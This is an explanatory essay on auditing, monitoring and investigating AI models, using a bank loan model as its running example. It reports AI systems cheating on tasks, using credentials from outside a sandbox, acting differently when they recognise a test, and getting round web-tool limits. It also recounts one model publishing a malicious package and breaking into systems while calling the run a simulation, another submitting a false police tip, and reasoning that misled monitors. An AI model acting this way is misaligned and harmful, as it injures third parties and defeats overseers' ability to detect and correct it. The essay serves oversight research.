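The researchers also tested whether the second model was necessary. They made changes too subtle to look odd, such as lengthening answers by about 10% or changing the indentation in code, and gave a similar agent access to only the altered model. The agent that could compare two models did better on almost every combination of change and condition.

The main limit of comparison is that it gives an agent no reason to report an oddity both models share. In one of the failures, the planted change was to the model's code indentation, but the agent with access to only that model reported that nearly every dog and cat in its stories was called Barnaby. The agent received no credit, although the oddity was real and the unaltered copy presumably had it too. If the habit had been a preference for one broker, auditing the single model would have been more useful than comparing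 the two.

The agent also missed a behaviour that researchers had planted by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 9B. The fine-tuned model assumed that its user was a woman, for example when someone asked what to wear to a wedding. Comparing it with the original, the agent reported shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model was an AI, but nothing about gender. Kempf and colleagues had tried both of their methods on a model with the same planted assumption, and both had missed it. They later found that this model never expressed the assumption in its answers to their test messages.

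Google DeepMind blames the model organism, which fine-tuning had damaged in ways that were easier to notice than the planted behaviour. The criticism is fair, but a real update can also change length, tone and formatting along with something important. The bank could first have the agent ignore differences in style, or direct it to questions about lending, where an assumption about the applicant would be more likely to affect the answer.

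### Using a comparison to flag single inputs

A comparison of weights can also serve as a monitor for individual decisions. Researchers have done this with the matrices that write the results of each layer into the model's activations. They subtracted the old matrices from the new ones and took the output directions $u$ of the largest parts of the change. For each new input, a program then measures how closely the activation $a$ at each token lines up with each direction:

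$$s = \frac{a \cdot u}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

The program tracks the range of $s$ on the inputs so far and flags any input whose $s$ falls outside it. Nobody needs to know beforehand what the directions mean or which inputs trigger the behaviour.

The program was tested on 13 models with a planted backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on. It monitored a simulated stream of ordinary conversations. For nine of the models, it always flagged the first input that used the backdoor, and for the other four it did so at least 44% of the time. It also flagged about 1% of ordinary inputs. On three models tested after training to remove certain knowledge, it detected requests for that knowledge 36% to 95% of the time and falsely flagged about 2% of ordinary inputs.

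For the loan model, this might reveal the condition that an investigator agent has trouble finding. If an update made the model favour one broker, that broker's first file might produce an unusual value of $s$. But as with monitors that check single actions, a 1% false alarm rate could mean that most flagged files are harmless, so a loan officer could not reject an application on a flag alone. The range also widens to include each new value, so later files from the same broker may pass without a flag. To catch these, the risk team could collect the files with the highest and lowest values for each direction and read them side by side, which would make the broker's name much easier to notice.

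## Audits, incidents and legal duties in practice

The risk team can compare flagged files side by side once real applications are coming in. Before an update goes live, the team has to create the situations that worry it and test the loan model in them. Developers of general-purpose models do this on a much larger scale. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI runs fixed sets of tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents look for misbehaviour.

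UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents. Audits mostly produce behavioural profiles, while incident investigators depend on the traces of single runs.

### How an audit produces a profile

Petri, the open-source tool whose summaries misdirected investigator agents in AuditBench, builds a profile in four steps. First, a person writes seed instructions, which are short descriptions of situations to test. For the loan model, one seed might describe a file without a payslip and a manager who wants every application approved by five o'clock.

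A language model, the auditor, then turns the seed into a simulated conversation. It plays the manager, makes up the results of any tools the loan model calls, and adapts each message to the loan model's last reply. When the conversation ends, another language model, the judge, scores the transcript for qualities such as deception or bizarre behaviour, then writes a short summary so that a person can decide which transcripts to read. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk lists much the same components for the company's automated auditor.

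The seeds and the number of conversations per seed both limit what a profile can cover. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 scenarios, or roughly two sessions each. If one scenario provoked a harmful act one time in ten, two sessions would miss it 81% of the time. Such an audit is better at measuring general tendencies than at catching rare acts. It found that Mythos Preview had improved on nearly every safety measure, yet the same model used a forbidden macro and added code to hide it.

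The judge can make mistakes too. UK AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples people had identified to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. AISI still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

### What current profiles report

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks. A month earlier, Anthropic had published results from tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

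The table also includes a rate from a hacking exercise that AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

| Behaviour | Model | Rate | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a task | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Runs of 25 scenarios |
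| Cheating on a task | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Runs of 25 scenarios |
| Cheating on a task | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Runs of 25 scenarios |
| Cheating on a task | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Runs of 25 scenarios |
| Cheating on a task | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Runs of 25 scenarios |
| Using outside credentials or files | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Scenarios in a weakened sandbox |
| Using outside credentials or files | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Scenarios in a weakened sandbox |
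| Using outside credentials or files | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | Scenarios in a weakened sandbox |
| Unsanctioned actions | Claude Mythos 5 | 21% | 43 runs of a hacking exercise |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their similar rates of 4.1% and 3.1% measure different behaviour in different tests. Even a single rate can be hard to interpret. If Gray Swan ran every scenario equally often, a model would score 4% whether it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or cheated once in every 25 runs of every scenario. A bank using the first model could avoid the one bad situation, but a bank using the second could do little about a small risk in all of them.

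The rate from AISI's exercise is also uncertain, because it comes from only 43 runs. A rough 95% range is 11% to 35%, but that covers only repeats of the same exercise, not how often Mythos 5 would do something similar in other work.

Some rates are calculated per output. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored involved unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task. If the bank's loan agent produced 50 outputs per application, a rate of 0.01% would mean one unwanted action per 200 applications, or 500 in a portfolio of 100,000.

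### Models that recognise a test

A low rate is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside a test. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share $s$ of test conversations. If it misbehaves at a rate $r$ when it has no suspicion and $r_s$ when it does, the audit measures

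$$(1-s)\,r + s\,r_s$$

With $s$ at 96%, a model that misbehaved half the time when unsuspecting and never when suspicious would have a measured rate of 2%. If suspicion made no difference, the two rates would be equal and the profile would be accurate. The 96% figure therefore does not show that the profile is wrong, because any error depends on how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic looks for this effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores the model's awareness of the test from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect that awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%. These percentages are global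 summaries built from readings of individual conversations. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives one such estimate from a small experiment. On a task where Fable 5.2 often cheated, adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the work tentative, but it suggests that part of Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on other tests could come from recognising that they are tests.

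The same doubt affects comparisons between model versions. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the incident in AISI's hacking exercise, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Sometimes a developer decides that a result is too unreliable to publish. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's reasons for withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests gave models the chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it had also recognised other tests without saying so.

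### Replies to the problem

One reply is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues extended Petri to imitate a coding assistant's work inside an AI laboratory, and tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research. None of the models could reliably tell the resulting transcripts from records of real deployment. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with the research. Those two models could also tell tests from deployment when prompted, so realism only partly solves the problem.

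A model may recognise a test from details such as inconsistent data from a simulated tool. The bank could reduce this risk by building test loan applications from real files, with names and account numbers replaced, and connecting the model to copies of its usual tools.

An auditor can also give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the incident from AISI's hacking exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised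 is much weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

Developers can profile real use instead of running artificial tests. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits after deployment can examine what a system actually did. Data that people donate from their own use also provide better evidence than simulated users do. But a profile of real use comes too late to prevent the first harmful act, and it may miss rare or dangerous situations. Diakopoulos considers audits before release particularly necessary for those situations. The bank could sensibly let the new loan model assess a month of applications without acting on its recommendations, and then compare the results with the model's profile from staged tests.

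### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four categories of unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

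A single rate of "unintended actions" would group a shortened link with a command run on somebody else's server. Records of individual cases show which site the model reached, what restriction it met and what it did next. An overseer needs those details to judge how serious a case is and whom to notify.

Anthropic observed these acts during evaluations and internal use. It most likely found them through automated searches of stored transcripts, which it ran during the summer before its report. The searches began after a more serious problem, when Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of those incidents, the company eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search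 found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe.

Those four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. A team reading transcripts at random would need to read about 167 million, more than a third of the total, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the seven. Only a search that examined every transcript, at least briefly, had a realistic chance of finding them.

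### Why the false police tip went unnoticed

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case that came to light in October. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about one of them.

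Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after it was submitted, according to Mitchell (2026), *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the submission. Most of the delay was in detecting the tip, since Anthropic knew about it for at most about three weeks before reporting it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

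The most likely reason for the delay is that Anthropic's checks were designed to catch other problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company introduced in August to stop models from aggressively probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. Haiku 4.5 did none of these things, because its task required it to use real websites. The search of 481 million transcripts was for incidents as severe as a break-in, and Anthropic published the results before discovering the tip. Either the search did not include the relevant transcript, or a false tip did not count as severe enough to report.

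This explanation is an inference from the dates and the design of the checks. The tip was also marked as spam, so the police had little reason to follow it up and trace it to Anthropic.

The tests of Haiku 4.5 before release would not have helped much either. The withheld results concerned a model that commits blackmail or attempts murder, while the problem began with an ordinary web form. A bank that let its loan agent practise on live websites could make the same mistake. A monitor that detected only intrusions would miss a false fraud report about a real customer, because submitting a form is a normal action. The bank would need a rule based on consequences, such as one that stops the agent before it sends any statement about a named person to an outside organisation.

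### What the records of single runs revealed

The investigation of the earlier break-ins shows that a single trace can add much to a profile but can also mislead. In each hacking exercise, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, because none of them had included both conflicting signs of whether the situation was real and a task that had no permitted solution.

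In the most serious case, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public site where programmers get most of their Python software. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to get money for one. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

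Throughout the run, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's stated reasoning.

Anthropic tested that reasoning by restarting the run from chosen points with the evidence altered. Clearer signs that the system was real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw each tool result without the rest of the conversation were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way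 allowed it to continue. Readings of the model's activations weakly supported this conclusion.

In another incident, a single trace was misleading in the opposite direction. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a copy, and later realised its mistake and stopped its attack. That trace suggests that the model behaves well once it knows the facts, but when Anthropic reran the transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases. The original outcome may have been luck, which only a rate over many reruns could reveal.

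The investigation also showed differences between acts that look alike in a table of results. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Clearer limits on permitted targets might therefore have helped a great deal. More evidence that the company was real would have made little difference, since the model had already recognised this.

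Anthropic then built simulated versions of the scenario to measure how often the behaviour occurred. In one version, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These rates are more relevant than the old profile, but they may not reflect behaviour outside tests, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

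When run on the original transcripts, new automated monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the harm as simulated. If the loan model invented a plausible reason for every unusual approval, a monitor that relied on its explanations could make the same mistake.

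Checking a summary against the underlying record can also catch an error that first looks like a fault in the test. When peralice skimmed runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's accounts of its work were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. The code showed that the grader was right. The numbers in the solution differed slightly from those the model had reported, and the difference mattered.

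### What European law requires

European law requires different explanations for different people. Most duties in the EU's AI Act (2024) concern "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to give clear instructions to the organisation that uses it. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. For the loan model, these instructions amount to a global summary.

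Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. The article does not prescribe a particular type of explanation, so two banks could both comply even if one's explanations helped loan officers catch errors far better than the other's. Article 12 requires the systems to log events automatically, which would give investigators a record to examine.

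The first draft of the EU AI Act had no specific duty to explain individual outputs. CERRE criticised this in 2023, arguing that such explanations were essential for effective oversight, safety and fundamental rights. Article 86 of the final Act gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected loan applicant could use this right even if a loan officer had signed the rejection.

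Data-protection law already provides a related right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to such decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but an organisation might satisfy the requirement by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests.

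The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement as well as a scientific one. If religion had caused the rejection, a language model's plausible paragraph about debt would not meet that requirement. The Court's suggestion of varying the data is close to the most reliable test in the experiments, which is to change one factor and run the model again. But an applicant cannot rerun the model, and may have no way to discover that the explanation is false.

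Several European laws describe the duty to explain in different words. CERRE found requirements for "reasons", the "main parameters" and "meaningful information about the logic involved". It identified four groups who might receive an explanation: data scientists, the people who operate a system, the people it affects, and regulators, judges or auditors. An explanation that suits one group may be useless to another.

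The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The delay does not affect the Court's ruling, which interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

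### Do the legal duties improve detection?

Nobody can yet measure whether Articles 13 and 14 help overseers find defects, because companies do not have to comply with them until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Experience with the GDPR gives some reason for caution, as CERRE warns that the regulation's transparency requirements can become box-ticking exercises with little connection to how people understand information. A notice has to be short enough to read, so it omits details that might matter to some readers. CERRE also warns that explanations can make users complacent, and most of the experiments with human reviewers support this.

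The right to an individual explanation might help reveal a pattern if rejected applicants compared their letters. However, by law each explanation goes to one person, and nobody has to collect them. A regulator could detect unequal treatment much more easily if it could request all of the bank's explanations for a year, together with the decisions and the applicants' data.

The evidence for letting outsiders examine the records themselves is better, although it comes from a voluntary agreement. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, the company was assembling transcripts for an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. While doing so, and before METR had examined anything, it noticed a set of transcripts that its search had missed. They contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

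The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and allowed employees to share confidential information. Diakopoulos argues that an audit's value depends on this kind of access and on the auditor's independence and methods. But an audit only produces information, and somebody else has to act on it. If an auditor found that the loan model favoured one broker, the bank or its regulator would still have to decide which loans to review and whether to withdraw the model.
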